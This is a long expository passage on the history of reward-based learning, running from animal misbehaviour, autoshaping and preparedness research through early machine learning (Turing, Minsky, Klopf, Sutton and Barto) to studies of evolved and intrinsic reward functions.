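Keller and Marian Breland, two former students of Skinner, ran a business training animals for fairs, museums and television. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they report conditioning more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. Some of the animals learned a task well and then gradually stopped doing it properly.

Keller and Marian Breland taught a raccoon to pick up a coin for food and then to drop the coin into a metal box. The raccoon was slow to let go, and would rub the coin against the inside of the box and pull it out again. When it had to deposit two coins for each reward, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in the box. The rubbing earned no food but kept getting worse, and the Brelands gave up the display.

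Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. They worked fast at first, but over weeks or months one pig after another began dropping the coin on the way, pushing it along the ground with its snout and tossing it in the air. Eventually a pig could take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, which was too slow to earn enough to eat. Making the pigs hungrier made the behavior worse.

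About a fifth of the chickens that had to peck a plastic capsule off a slide began dragging capsules into the cage and hammering them on the floor. The Brelands recognised this behaviour, and similar behaviour in pigs and raccoons, as the way each species deals with food in the wild. Chickens break open seed pods, pigs root, and raccoons rub crayfish, which can remove the shell. The Brelands called this shift towards instinctive behaviour "instinctive drift".

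The paper has few numbers, no control groups and only a small selection of the many available examples. Poor training is still an unlikely explanation, because the pigs had performed well for weeks. Their behaviour also conflicts with the law of effect, since banking the coin brought food and rooting delayed it. Marian Breland Bailey recalls in CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms* that biologists welcomed the paper, while critics among behaviour analysts, and at first Skinner, thought the couple were deserting the field.

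An experimenter can also mistake an instinct for something that reward has taught. In 1946 Edwin Guthrie and George Horton put cats in a transparent box that opened when they rubbed against a pole. The cats rubbed in much the same way each time, and for over 30 years textbooks said that release from the box had taught them to do so. Moore and Stuttard (1979) tried a box in which rubbing did nothing. Their cats rubbed the pole anyway, as cats do when they greet people. Release may still have made Guthrie and Horton's cats rub more often, but the experimenters had not measured how often a cat would rub without it.

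### Pecking away a meal

Brown and Jenkins (1968), in *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*, studied this kind of behaviour in pigeons under controlled conditions. They lit a key briefly and then gave the bird grain regardless of what it had done, without shaping it to peck. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, report that 68 of 70 birds pecked the key within 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Birds that got the grain before the light, or at unrelated times, did not reliably start pecking. Garcia describes pigeons that pecked the key as if it were grain when they expected grain, and pumped at it as if drinking when they expected water.

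Reward cannot explain a bird's first peck, but the grain might have strengthened later pecks by accident. David and Harriet Williams ruled this out in 1969 by cancelling the grain whenever a bird pecked the lit key. A bird that left the key alone for six seconds got its food. Of the ten birds trained under this rule from the start, all began to peck and nine kept pecking. Other birds, which had earned food by pecking before the rule changed, kept pecking for more than 1,000 trials.

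The birds had learned something about the consequences of pecking. When a second key lit up alongside the first and pecking it did no harm, they pecked mainly at the second. When the experimenters swapped the two keys, the birds soon switched. They seem to have found it easier to learn where to peck than to stop pecking. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, Schwartz and Williams (1972) distinguished brief pecks, which they traced to normal feeding, from longer ones. Rewarding particular kinds of peck changed the frequency of long pecks but not of brief ones.

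In 2006 Federico Sanabria and colleagues found much less harmful pecking under a similar rule, and one of the Williamses' pigeons had collected over 90% of its grain. In *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014) suggest that some birds are drawn to the signal for food and others to the place where food appears. They simulated both studies' results mainly by changing one number, but they chose its values by hand. The procedures also differed, since the key stayed lit after a peck in the later experiment.

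### Knowing better and pecking anyway

A standard artificial learner would stop pecking once it had learned that pecks cancel food. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, add an innate pull towards anything that predicts food. Their simulated pigeon learns the average amount of food per trial, v, the value of withholding a peck, q(wait), and the value of pecking, q(peck). The balance in favour of waiting is

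x = (1 − ω)(q(wait) − q(peck)) − ωv

where ω (omega), between 0 and 1, is the weight of the innate pull. The probability of waiting is 1/(1 + e^(−5x)), and the 5 sets how firmly the bird follows the balance.

Suppose the bird has learned perfectly that waiting is worth 1 and pecking 0. With ω = 0, x is 1 and the bird waits on 99% of trials. With ω = 0.8, x is 0.2 − 0.8v. If the bird got food on every trial, v would be 1, x would be −0.6, and the bird would wait on only 5% of trials. But the bird loses food when it pecks, so v falls and the light becomes less attractive. The simulated bird settles at waiting on about 38% of trials and misses food on the other 62%, even though all its learned values are correct.

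Dayan and colleagues cite behavior in other animals that this might explain. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger found that chicks could not learn to run away from food to reach it. Wolfgang Köhler described dogs that ran around a fence to get food if he released them far away. If he released them close to the fence, they ran straight at the food and never reached it.

The model might also explain why the Brelands' pigs took weeks to start rooting. An animal that is still thinking about outcomes can see that rooting delays its meal. Once it acts out of habit, it no longer considers the outcome, so the innate response has less to compete with. Dayan and colleagues propose testing this by damaging the brain areas that support each kind of control.

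### What a frightened animal can learn

In 1970 Robert Bolles argued that innate responses matter even more when an animal is afraid. A mouse cannot learn by trial and error to escape from owls, because its first error would probably kill it. It must already have defences such as freezing and fleeing. Bolles called these species-specific defence reactions, and thought that a frightened animal does little else. It therefore learns quickly to avoid a shock by fleeing, but slowly if it must do something unrelated to defence.

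Rats learn to run from a shock within a few trials but can take hundreds to learn to press a lever to avoid one. Pigeons readily peck for food but have great trouble learning to peck a key to avoid a shock. Bolles's account would also explain why Solomon's dogs learned to jump a barrier much sooner than to lift a paw. On this account, some lessons are hard but not impossible, since Sidman's rats did learn to postpone shocks with a lever. Punishing a defence reaction can even increase it. Dayan and colleagues mention a 1967 report that squirrel monkeys punished for biting a restraining leash tended to bite it more.

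### Preparedness and the general rule

Martin Seligman brought many of these findings together in 1970. He proposed that evolution has prepared each species to connect certain events, left it unprepared to connect others, and made it "contraprepared" for some, meaning it learns the connection only with great difficulty or not at all. He thought the laws of learning might differ with the degree of preparedness. *Decline of Old Assumptions* points out that Thorndike had already listed being prepared to learn among the conditions for fast learning. Seligman (1980) complained that psychologists often cited the idea but had hardly changed how they did research.

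Preparedness, like the law of effect, can be a circular explanation. If we call a connection prepared because the animal learns it quickly, we can't explain the quick learning by preparedness. The idea becomes testable when a researcher predicts from a species' way of life what it will learn easily, or finds the bias in newborn animals, as Gemberling and Domjan did.

General learning rules can still hold if the speed of learning depends on what the animal is learning about. The Rescorla–Wagner rule has to be changed slightly to allow this. Its speed of learning is αβ, where α depends only on the signal and β only on the outcome. Garcia and Koelling's sick rats learned more about the taste than about the light and noise, which requires a larger α for the taste. Their shocked rats learned more about the light and noise, which requires a smaller one. Giving each combination of signal and outcome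 its own rate removes the contradiction. If the rate is 0.9 for taste and sickness, one pairing produces 90% of the greatest possible strength of association. If it is 0.01 for light and sickness, reaching the same strength takes about 230 pairings.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) offered a different general account, modelled on natural selection. In their account, one set of principles determines what an animal does in a situation before any reward comes, and another determines how reinforcement eliminates some of that behaviour. They intended the account to cover both instinctive drift and the pigeons' pecking.

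Both replies keep a general rule but let the details differ between species. So to predict what a rat will learn, we need to know the rule and also the rat's learning rates, how long it remembers each kind of event, and what it does by instinct when it expects food or danger.

### More than a reward function

Rats inherit information about the likely causes of illness as well as a dislike of being ill. Suppose a programmer builds an artificial rat and copies the real animal's rewards exactly, with −10 for a bout of sickness and −10 for a shock. A standard learner receives only the −10, which doesn't indicate whether the cause was more likely to be something the rat ate or something it saw or heard. The artificial rat would therefore associate nausea with a flashing light as readily as with a strange taste. If the nausea began half an hour later, it might associate it with neither and eat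 the same poison again.

It is less clear whether innate responses are worth copying. A standard learner has no built-in preference between pecking and waiting, so it can learn either one, and it would do better than most of the Williamses' pigeons. But it would have to learn by trial that pecking is useful. Dayan and colleagues note that pigeons take less time to start pecking reliably when a light merely predicts food than when the experimenter rewards only their pecks. The instinct makes pigeons lose food in the Williamses' experiment, but elsewhere pecking at grain rarely stops a pigeon from getting it.

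## How the idea of innate reward entered computer science

The first people to build learning machines copied reward and punishment from animals, but they left out nearly all the inherited responses and learning biases that accompany them in animals. Alan Turing described the earliest design in a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory in London. His machine starts with most of its instructions missing, and a trainer fills them in using two signals, one for pleasure and one for pain.

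### Turing's pleasure-pain machine

Turing's P-type machine has a fixed number of states. In each state, it performs a set action and then looks up a 0 or a 1 in a table to determine its next state. If the digit is missing, the machine picks one at random and marks it as tentative. A pain signal erases all tentative digits, while a pleasure signal makes them permanent.

*On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 1996) gives a simplified example with five states. To find the next state, the machine doubles its current state's number, adds the digit, and takes the remainder after dividing by 5.

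Suppose the machine starts in state 2. It performs action B, and the permanent 0 sends it to state 4. There it performs action A, finds no digit and happens to pick 0, which leads to state 3, because 8 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 3. In state 3 it performs B, and the tentative 1 sends it back to state 2, because 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. The machine will now repeat this cycle until the trainer steps in.

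| State | Action | Digit at the start | After one round | After pleasure | After pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None | None | None | None |
| 2 | B | 0, permanent | 0, permanent | 0, permanent | 0, permanent |
| 3 | B | 1, tentative | 1, tentative | 1, permanent | None |
| 4 | A | None | 0, tentative | 0, permanent | None |
| 5 | B | 1, permanent | 1, permanent | 1, permanent | 1, permanent |

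After a pain signal, the machine must make another random choice. If it picks 1 in state 4, it stays in state 4, because 9 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 4, and it keeps performing A.

Pain erases the digit in state 3 even if only the digit in state 4 caused the error. It doesn't affect permanent digits, so the machine can never unlearn a mistake that the trainer has rewarded. A rat, by contrast, eventually stops pressing a lever that no longer produces food.

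Turing's rules hardwire the effects of pleasure and pain before training begins. But the machine has no body and nothing like hunger, so it gets pleasure only when the trainer decides to give it.

Working on paper, Turing gave one of these machines an external memory and trained it until it could carry out any computation. He called his method "perhaps a little disappointing" because it needed a very clever trainer and wasn't much like teaching a child. In 1950 he added that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given.

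Half a century later, Rouly's *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines* used Turing's rule to control simulated mice that had to find food by smell. Rouly defined pleasure as the reduction of a drive, which was Hull's idea, not Turing's. Most of the 255 mice failed to learn to survive. Three learned to stay beside the food instead of exploring, and lived until Rouly had to stop the program.

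Turing's design had little influence on later researchers. His report did not appear in print until 1968, and Copeland and Proudfoot found that the other pioneers of neural networks didn't know about it. Those pioneers arrived at learning by reward independently.

### Early learning machines

In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark used a digital computer to simulate a small neural network that learned from reward. That year Marvin Minsky described an analogue network of this kind in his doctoral thesis at Princeton. Claude Shannon built Theseus, an electromechanical mouse, to find its way through a maze.

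Minsky recalls his machine, the Snarc, in *Reinforcement and Reward*, a chapter of his book *The Society of Mind*. The Snarc had forty units, each connected more or less at random to several others. After a success, a reward strengthened the connections that the machine had used. The machine quickly learned to get through an easy maze while avoiding a predator, but never learned to solve hard problems.

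The trouble was that the same unit often produced a good move at one moment and a bad move at another. Suppose a unit can send the machine left or right, and both connections have a strength of 1. On a successful run, the machine first goes right, which is the wrong way, then comes back and goes left. If the reward adds 1 to every connection used, both now have a strength of 2, and the unit is still equally likely to send the machine either way.

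Rewarding only the last few moments before each success would have limited Minsky's machine to learning short tasks. Rewarding a longer period strengthens more bad moves and overwrites earlier learning.

In 1961 Minsky named the credit-assignment problem, which is how a machine should divide credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it. Thorndike's cats had an easy version, because clawing the loop opened the door immediately. Chess is harder because the move that decides the game may come thirty moves before the end.

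Minsky suggested rewarding the machine for reaching intermediate goals. He also suggested adding a device that learns which signals usually come before a reward and then treats those signals as rewards. He took this second idea from psychologists' work on secondary reinforcers. But he warned that if learned rewards could give value to further signals, the machine's values might drift until they were no longer useful.

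Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he described in 1959, could give a good early move credit long before the game ended. It scored each position with a formula and searched several moves ahead. Then it adjusted the formula to bring the current position's score closer to the score of the position play would probably reach. The program learned to play better than Samuel, though not as well as expert players.

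### Why trial and error faded

Despite these beginnings, few researchers worked on learning by reward in the 1960s and 1970s. Barto argues that many who thought they were studying trial and error were actually studying error correction.

Suppose a program answers 4 when the right answer is 7. A teacher would say that the answer is 3 too low, which shows how to correct it. A critic would give only a score, such as −9, which doesn't show whether the answer is too high or too low. The program then has to try another answer, perhaps 5, and check whether the score improves. Learning from a critic is slower, but the critic doesn't need to know the right answer, just as a coach can judge a jump by its length without knowing which nerve cells should have fired.

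Farley and Clark's first network learned from a critic, but their second paper, in 1955, was entirely about recognising patterns. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff described their error-correcting network as a boss looking for a better worker by trial and error, although the network was trained with the right answers. Widrow returned to what he called "learning with a critic" in 1973, but few others followed. By then most researchers in artificial intelligence had turned to symbolic reasoning and regarded trial and error as a weak method.

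Barto has a stake in this account, which presents his own later work as the revival of a neglected idea. Minsky's experience suggests a simpler reason for the neglect, that early reward learners were bad at hard problems. In 1961 Minsky doubted that such gradual learning should be central to artificial intelligence. Both explanations are probably partly right, because researchers who had confused the two kinds of learning were unlikely to solve the credit-assignment problem.

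### Klopf's hedonistic neuron

Harry Klopf, a scientist working for the US Air Force, revived the idea in 1972. He proposed that every neuron is a hedonist that works to increase its own excitation, which he treated as pleasure, and to reduce its own inhibition, which he treated as pain. In his theory, when a neuron fires, the connections that helped make it fire briefly become open to change. They grow stronger if excitation follows and weaker if inhibition follows, which is Thorndike's law of effect applied to a single cell.

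Klopf also disagreed with Hull and others who thought the purpose of behaviour is to keep the body in balance. He thought organisms try to maximise something, and that balance is only a subgoal. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difference with two kinds of search. Someone looking for a particular website stops on finding it, but someone looking for the best-tasting wine always has a reason to try another bottle.

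Hull's and Klopf's views are easy to combine in practice, since a program can maximise how close its body stays to a set point, as Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals do. But in Klopf's view, reducing a drive is only one of many things a designer could choose to reward.

From 1977 the Air Force paid for a project at the University of Massachusetts to find out whether Klopf's ideas were new and worth pursuing. Andrew Barto worked on it as a young researcher, and Richard Sutton joined as a graduate student. In their final report, *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (1981), Barto and Sutton concluded that nobody had studied networks whose parts could each seek a goal. They showed that simple networks of this kind could search for the most rewarding response to a situation without a teacher to supply that response.

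It is still unclear whether real neurons learn as Klopf proposed. Barto thinks the mouse experiment in which dopamine strengthened particular patterns of brain activity makes the idea more plausible, but he accepts that there are other explanations.

### Balancing a pole

In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. It pushed the cart left or right with a fixed force 50 times per simulated second. It sorted every situation into one of 162 categories by the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed. If the pole tilted more than 12 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track, the program received −1 and the trial ended. It received 0 at all other times, so it never got a reward for keeping the pole up.

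The program had two parts. An "actor" chose the pushes, and an "adaptive critic" used temporal-difference learning to predict the coming penalty. The actor learned from changes in the critic's predictions, so it could learn before the pole fell.

Suppose that γ is 0.9. A state in which the pole will fall on the next step is worth −1, a state two steps from a fall is worth −0.9, and a state twenty steps from a fall is worth about −0.135. If a push takes the cart from the second of these states to the third, the prediction error is

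δ = 0 + 0.9 × (−0.135) − (−0.9) = +0.78

This positive error strengthens the push although nothing good has happened, just as avoiding a shock strengthens a dog's jump. Without the discount, a penalty of −1 would count the same whenever it came, so a program that predicted an eventual fall would gain nothing by delaying it.

The new program kept the pole up much longer than BOXES, an earlier pole-balancing program by Donald Michie and Roger Chambers. BOXES scored each choice by how long the pole stayed up afterwards and did not predict failure.

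The pole-balancer took very little from animals. It had a single punishment and a way to predict it, but no reflexes, bodily needs or innate idea of which push might have caused a fall. Barto acknowledges that the theory leaves out much of what psychologists know about motivation. He gives the example of rats that had learned to run along an alley for food while hungry. When tested well fed, they ran more slowly at once, before they could learn that food was now worth less to them. A learner that only stores values would have slowed down gradually.

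### What the researchers borrowed

Klopf borrowed the law of effect from psychology, and Minsky borrowed secondary reinforcement. Other similarities between animals and machines arose without borrowing. According to Sutton and Barto's textbook, Samuel apparently based his checkers program more on Shannon's ideas about computer chess than on animal research. Widrow and Hoff's 1960 error-correction rule is essentially the same as the rule Rescorla and Wagner published for animal learning in 1972.

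Sutton developed temporal-difference learning partly from research on conditioning, and he and Barto fully appreciated only later how closely it resembled Samuel's method. Temporal-difference learning also turned out to be closely related to dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman had developed in the 1950s for planning a series of decisions. Barto found no sign that Bellman and Samuel knew of each other's work.

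Sutton published temporal-difference learning in the 1980s, before the key dopamine recordings from monkeys, so it was not designed to imitate dopamine. In 1993 Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski used the same kind of prediction to model how a widely spread chemical signal could guide learning in the brain. Their simulated bee chose between blue and yellow flowers and learned how much reward to expect from each colour.

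Barto thinks this unplanned match shows that the algorithms capture something important about the brain. It is better evidence than a planned match would be, but the algorithms and the dopamine findings were not completely independent. Sutton and Barto had studied how animals learn to predict events, and dopamine neurons help produce that learning, so any theory that explained the behaviour well had some chance of resembling the brain process behind it.

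### Two diagrams of reward

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has one box for the agent and one for its environment. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) compare it with another diagram in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*

In the usual diagram, a critic in the outside world produces the reward. This critic is fixed, unlike the adaptive critic in the pole-balancer, which learns. In the second diagram, a box marked "organism" contains the learner and an internal environment. The organism receives sensations from the outside world, and a critic in the internal environment turns them into rewards for the learner.

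Singh and colleagues call the first diagram "seriously misleading" for anyone comparing the theory with animals, since an animal's reward signal comes from its own body. The first diagram also cannot represent Olds's electrode, which rewarded rats without changing their surroundings. The second diagram can represent it as a current that bypasses the critic.

Monkeys will press a bar just to look out of a window, and young animals explore too soon after birth to have learned that exploring leads to food. Barto argues that such behaviour fits the theory easily once the critic is inside the organism, although the first diagram can suggest that a learner can work only for rewards that someone else provides. Novelty depends on what the animal remembers, and its memory is part of the internal environment, so a critic there can reward novelty in the same way as food.

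Barto adds that the learner's "actions" may also occur inside the body, such as releasing a hormone, and that one organism might contain several learners with different rewards.

The usual diagram, which shows reward coming from outside the learner, is accurate for some machines. Turing's trainer, for example, stood outside the machine and decided when to give it pleasure, but animals do not get their rewards in this way.

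### Can one number express any goal?

Sutton's reward hypothesis is a much broader claim than Klopf's. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton go further and argue that maximising reward could produce intelligence. They imagine a squirrel whose reward is to minimise hunger. To get enough nuts, it has to see them, climb to them, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from stealing them. Each of these abilities develops because it helps the squirrel eat, so none needs its own reward.

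One objection is that an ability can be useful without being easy to learn from reward. Garcia's rats would have struggled to learn what had made them sick without an inherited tendency to link sickness to tastes. Silver and colleagues accept that they offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need. Large language models also get much of their ability from predicting text before anyone trains them with rewards. This suggests that reward alone is not the fastest way to acquire abilities, though it could still be enough in principle.

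Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that a single number is not enough for an agent with several objectives. They argued that the agent should keep a separate total for each objective, partly because a large gain on one could otherwise hide serious harm to another. Silver and colleagues had argued that one number can combine several objectives, but this is true only of some ways of combining them.

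Suppose a robot needs food and water, and we want the smaller of its two supplies to be as large as possible. It can collect 10 units of food, 10 units of water, or 5 units of each, so we want it to choose 5 of each. If every unit earns a reward of 1, all three plans earn 10. If one resource earns slightly more per unit, the robot collects only that resource. No fixed reward per unit makes the balanced plan better than both alternatives. Keramati and Gutkin's reward function avoids this problem because its reward for food falls as the animal fills up.

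David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that some goals are impossible to express with a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms and presses a left or right button in each. We want it to press the same button in both rooms, but we don't care which. For left-left to beat left-right, pressing left in the second room must earn more than pressing right. But for right-right to beat right-left, pressing right there must earn more, so no such reward can express this goal.

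The designer can solve this by making the robot's state include the last button it pressed and rewarding the robot for pressing that button again. So the proven limit applies to rewards for a given description of the world, and a richer description can sometimes remove it.

In 2023 Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds: a goal must satisfy four standard conditions for rational choice and a fifth condition about time. One of the standard conditions rules out absolute priorities. If a robot gets a reward of 1 for a meal and −1,000 for injuring someone, it will accept any risk of injury below one in a thousand to get the meal. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never makes it zero. A person who thinks no meal justifies any risk of injury has a goal that no finite reward can express.

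The condition about time implies that adding the same delay before two options should not reverse the choice between them. The pigeons that chose between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one broke this condition by switching to the larger reward when both were delayed further. Reward affects the pigeons' choices, but those choices do not maximise any single total of the kind Sutton's hypothesis describes.

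## Evolution as the source of reward functions

Natural selection favours fitness, which is an animal's success at surviving and reproducing. Most of an animal's rewards come long before its number of offspring is known. Sugar rewards a rat within moments, although one mouthful may not affect how many young it has. Some rewards seem unconnected to survival, and around 1950 experimenters found several of these in monkeys.

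### Puzzles and windows

In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles. The monkeys worked at them for hours, although they got no food for solving them. Harlow proposed that monkeys have a drive to manipulate things, and described their behaviour as "intrinsically motivated".

In 1953 his colleague Robert Butler shut monkeys in a box with two small doors marked with different colours. If a monkey pushed the correct door, it could look out at the laboratory for 30 seconds. The monkeys learned which colour to choose. Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance* describes a later version by Butler and Harlow in which the sight of a toy train was a stronger incentive than the sight of a bowl of fruit.

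*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues) lists similar findings in rats. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Hull's theory of drive reduction doesn't easily explain this, because exploring doesn't reduce hunger, thirst or pain.

Singh and colleagues treat intrinsic reward, meaning reward for exploring, playing or handling things, as primary. A follower of Hull could argue that exploring is a secondary reinforcer, since it has often led to food. They reject this because children explore too soon after birth to have learned the link, and because the chance to explore stays rewarding without any food, whereas the brass slugs soon stopped being rewarding to Wolfe's chimpanzees without it.

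The experiments are weaker evidence of how strong this reward is, because a monkey in a bare cage has little else to do. By Herrnstein's formula, even a weak reward can produce a lot of behaviour when nothing competes with it.

### Inheriting an evaluation

If evolution made exploring rewarding, a simulated population should be able to evolve rewards too. Ackley and Littman (1991) tested whether agents could learn when natural selection was their only source of feedback. Their agents lived on a grid with walls, plants to eat, trees to hide in and carnivores to avoid.

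Each agent inherited two small neural networks. One chose its moves and could change through learning during the agent's life. The other scored how good the current situation looked and stayed fixed from birth to death. When the score rose from one moment to the next, the agent became more likely to repeat its last move in a similar situation, and when the score fell, it became less likely to.

Suppose an agent's inherited network gives open ground a score of 0.5 and a nearby plant 0.7. Walking up to a plant then produces a reward of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the agent learns to approach plants. An agent whose network gives plants 0.3 learns to avoid them and will probably starve before it reproduces. A third might inherit a high score for carnivores and learn to walk towards them. Over generations, the scores that lead agents to learn useful behaviour should become more common, although nobody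 specified what the agents should value.

Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. They then ran one of these populations far past the original time limit, until it died out.

During the long run, the population came to depend less on learning. Selection at first mainly preserved the genes that made plants attractive, and later preserved the genes that made newborn agents approach plants without learning to. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Learning keeps a population alive long enough for behavior that each generation had to learn to evolve into instinct. Once the agents had good instincts, a bad evaluation did them less harm, so selection removed bad evaluations more slowly.

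The original paper included no statistical tests and left out details such as the learning rates. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran 4,000 trials of each type of agent. A trial ended when every agent had died, or after 2,000 steps. They also tried agents that used two adjustable rules in place of each neural network. These are the average survival times in steps:

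| Type of agent | Neural networks | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

Neural agents with fixed settings lasted 905 steps, and agents that moved at random lasted 864. Combining learning and evolution again worked best, but evolution added only 60 steps to what neural agents achieved by learning alone. Neural agents that evolved but could not learn did worse than agents that moved at random, although rule-based agents of the same kind did better. Evolution had little time to work in 2,000 steps, so these trials are a better test of learning than of evolved rewards. Switching from neural networks to rules made more difference than adding evolution, which suggests that the value of an inherited evaluation depends heavily on the learner that uses it.

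### The optimal reward function

In 2009 Singh and colleagues asked which reward function would give a particular learner the highest fitness. They defined this as the optimal reward function:

r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

R is the set of reward functions the agent could have. The history h is everything that happens in one lifetime while the agent learns from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime, such as the number of meals or offspring. E is the average over chance events and over the environments the agent might be born into.

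Suppose an agent is equally likely to be born in a forest or a desert. One reward function leads it to 100 meals in the forest and none in the desert, for an average of 50. Another leads to 60 meals in either place. The second is better on average, even though the first is better in the forest.

Finding r* requires one search inside another. An agent searches during its life for behaviour that earns more reward, while evolution or a programmer searches across many lives for reward functions that lead to higher fitness. Singh and colleagues expected the reward function to capture what all the environments have in common, such as water being useful, and learning to capture what differs, such as where the water is.

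If r* were the obvious candidate, a reward that comes exactly when fitness rises, an animal might get no reward until its first child was born, and would have to survive its own childhood by luck. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels argued in 2006 that a creature can do better by valuing intermediate steps such as eating and sex, unless it fully understands how the world works. Such a creature would do best to want as many descendants as possible.

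If R includes the fitness-based reward, r* is at least as good by definition, but the two could be the same. We can't tell from the formula how much better these intermediate rewards are, so Singh and colleagues compared thousands of reward functions in two small worlds.

### Food and water

The first world was a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls with gaps in them. Throughout each lifetime, one corner had food and another had water, but the corners changed from one lifetime to the next. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for a single step. Drinking relieved its thirst, which then had a 10% chance of returning at each step. The agent could not eat while it was thirsty.

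An agent's fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry, and drinking added nothing. The researchers compared 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a number to each combination of hunger and thirst. They gave every function the learning rate and amount of random exploration that suited it best, so the fitness-based rewards didn't lose because of poor settings. The best function was this:

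| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore lost an extra 0.04 per step if it was also thirsty. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. The bottom row looks odd because it gives a higher reward for being thirsty. Singh and colleagues left that row out when they calculated the penalty, since agents were rarely in those two states.

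The penalty probably helps because the agent's reward rises by 0.04 as soon as drinking ends its thirst. Without the penalty, an agent that drinks gets no reward until it has crossed the grid and eaten, and it has to do this several times before the value of the meal spreads back to the water.

If the penalty for thirst is too large, the agent drinks instead of eating. Suppose the food is ten steps from the water, a meal gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent turns back as soon as it gets thirsty. It has a 35% chance of reaching the food in time, and can then eat about ten meals before getting thirsty again. The average trip brings 3.5 meals, for a reward of 1.75, and about 6.5 thirsty steps on the way back. A penalty of 0.04 per thirsty step totals 0.26, so the trip is worthwhile, but a penalty of 0.5 totals 3.25, so the agent does better if it stays by the water. In the experiment, some reward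 functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time than the best one did, but those agents ate too little.

The simplest fitness-based reward, a positive number for eating and zero for everything else, did very badly. The better fitness-based functions added a small penalty for every hungry step. This makes untried actions look attractive, much as the constant pain signal did for Petrowski and Gašić's agents. Since fitness-based functions could already encourage agents to try new actions this way, that effect doesn't explain why a separate penalty for thirst improved on them.

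The researchers had tested only a coarse set of values. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used simulated evolution to search for reward functions in the same world and found one that did better than their best. The method bred small programs that calculated a reward, keeping those that led agents to eat more. It still worked when Niekum gave the programs up to four meaningless random numbers as extra inputs. These were early results from one small problem, but they suggest that selection can find which features of a world are worth rewarding without a list of every possible reward function.

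### Opening empty boxes

The second world had a box in each of two corners. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped one step after the agent opened the box, so the agent had to eat immediately. At each step, an open box had a 10% chance of closing and refilling with food. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate.

Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions under two conditions. In the first, agents lived for 10,000 steps and could find food throughout. In the second, they lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes were empty for the first half of their lives. A box counts as half-open in the single step after the agent opens it. These were the best rewards for each condition:

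| Situation | Food throughout life | Food in the second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open and the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open and the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open and the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
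| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In both conditions, a hungry agent got more reward for having just opened a box than for anything else except eating. In the second condition, agents with the best reward function spent the first half of their lives running between the two empty boxes and opening them. When food appeared at step 10,000, they had already learned how to reach both boxes and began eating at nearly their full rate. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes was useful.

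The agents also learned to use both boxes, which was efficient because an open box took an average of ten steps to close and the walk to the other box was usually shorter. With the fitness-based reward, they mostly waited beside one box. As with thirst, the reward for boxes was too strong in some functions, and agents opened boxes so often that they didn't take the time to eat.

Anyone watching the first half of such a life would probably call it play. The agent gets no food and has no information that food is coming, but the search that chose its reward function compared whole lifetimes, including the half with food. Evolution can similarly favour play without foresight if playful young animals in earlier generations left more offspring as adults.

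A temporary hint, such as the shaping reward that programmers sometimes add, would not have worked as well. This kind of shaping is different from Skinner's. It speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best, and has the same effect as giving the agent better initial estimates. Experience gradually replaces those estimates, so after thousands of steps with empty boxes the agent might have lost interest in them just before the food arrived. An intrinsic reward lasts because it is part of what the agent is trying to get.

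Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and ordinary rewards differ only in degree. Sex is more directly connected with having descendants than play is, but it doesn't guarantee them either. On this view, every primary reward is a stand-in for fitness that can fail in conditions unlike those in which it evolved.

### Rewards for a limited learner

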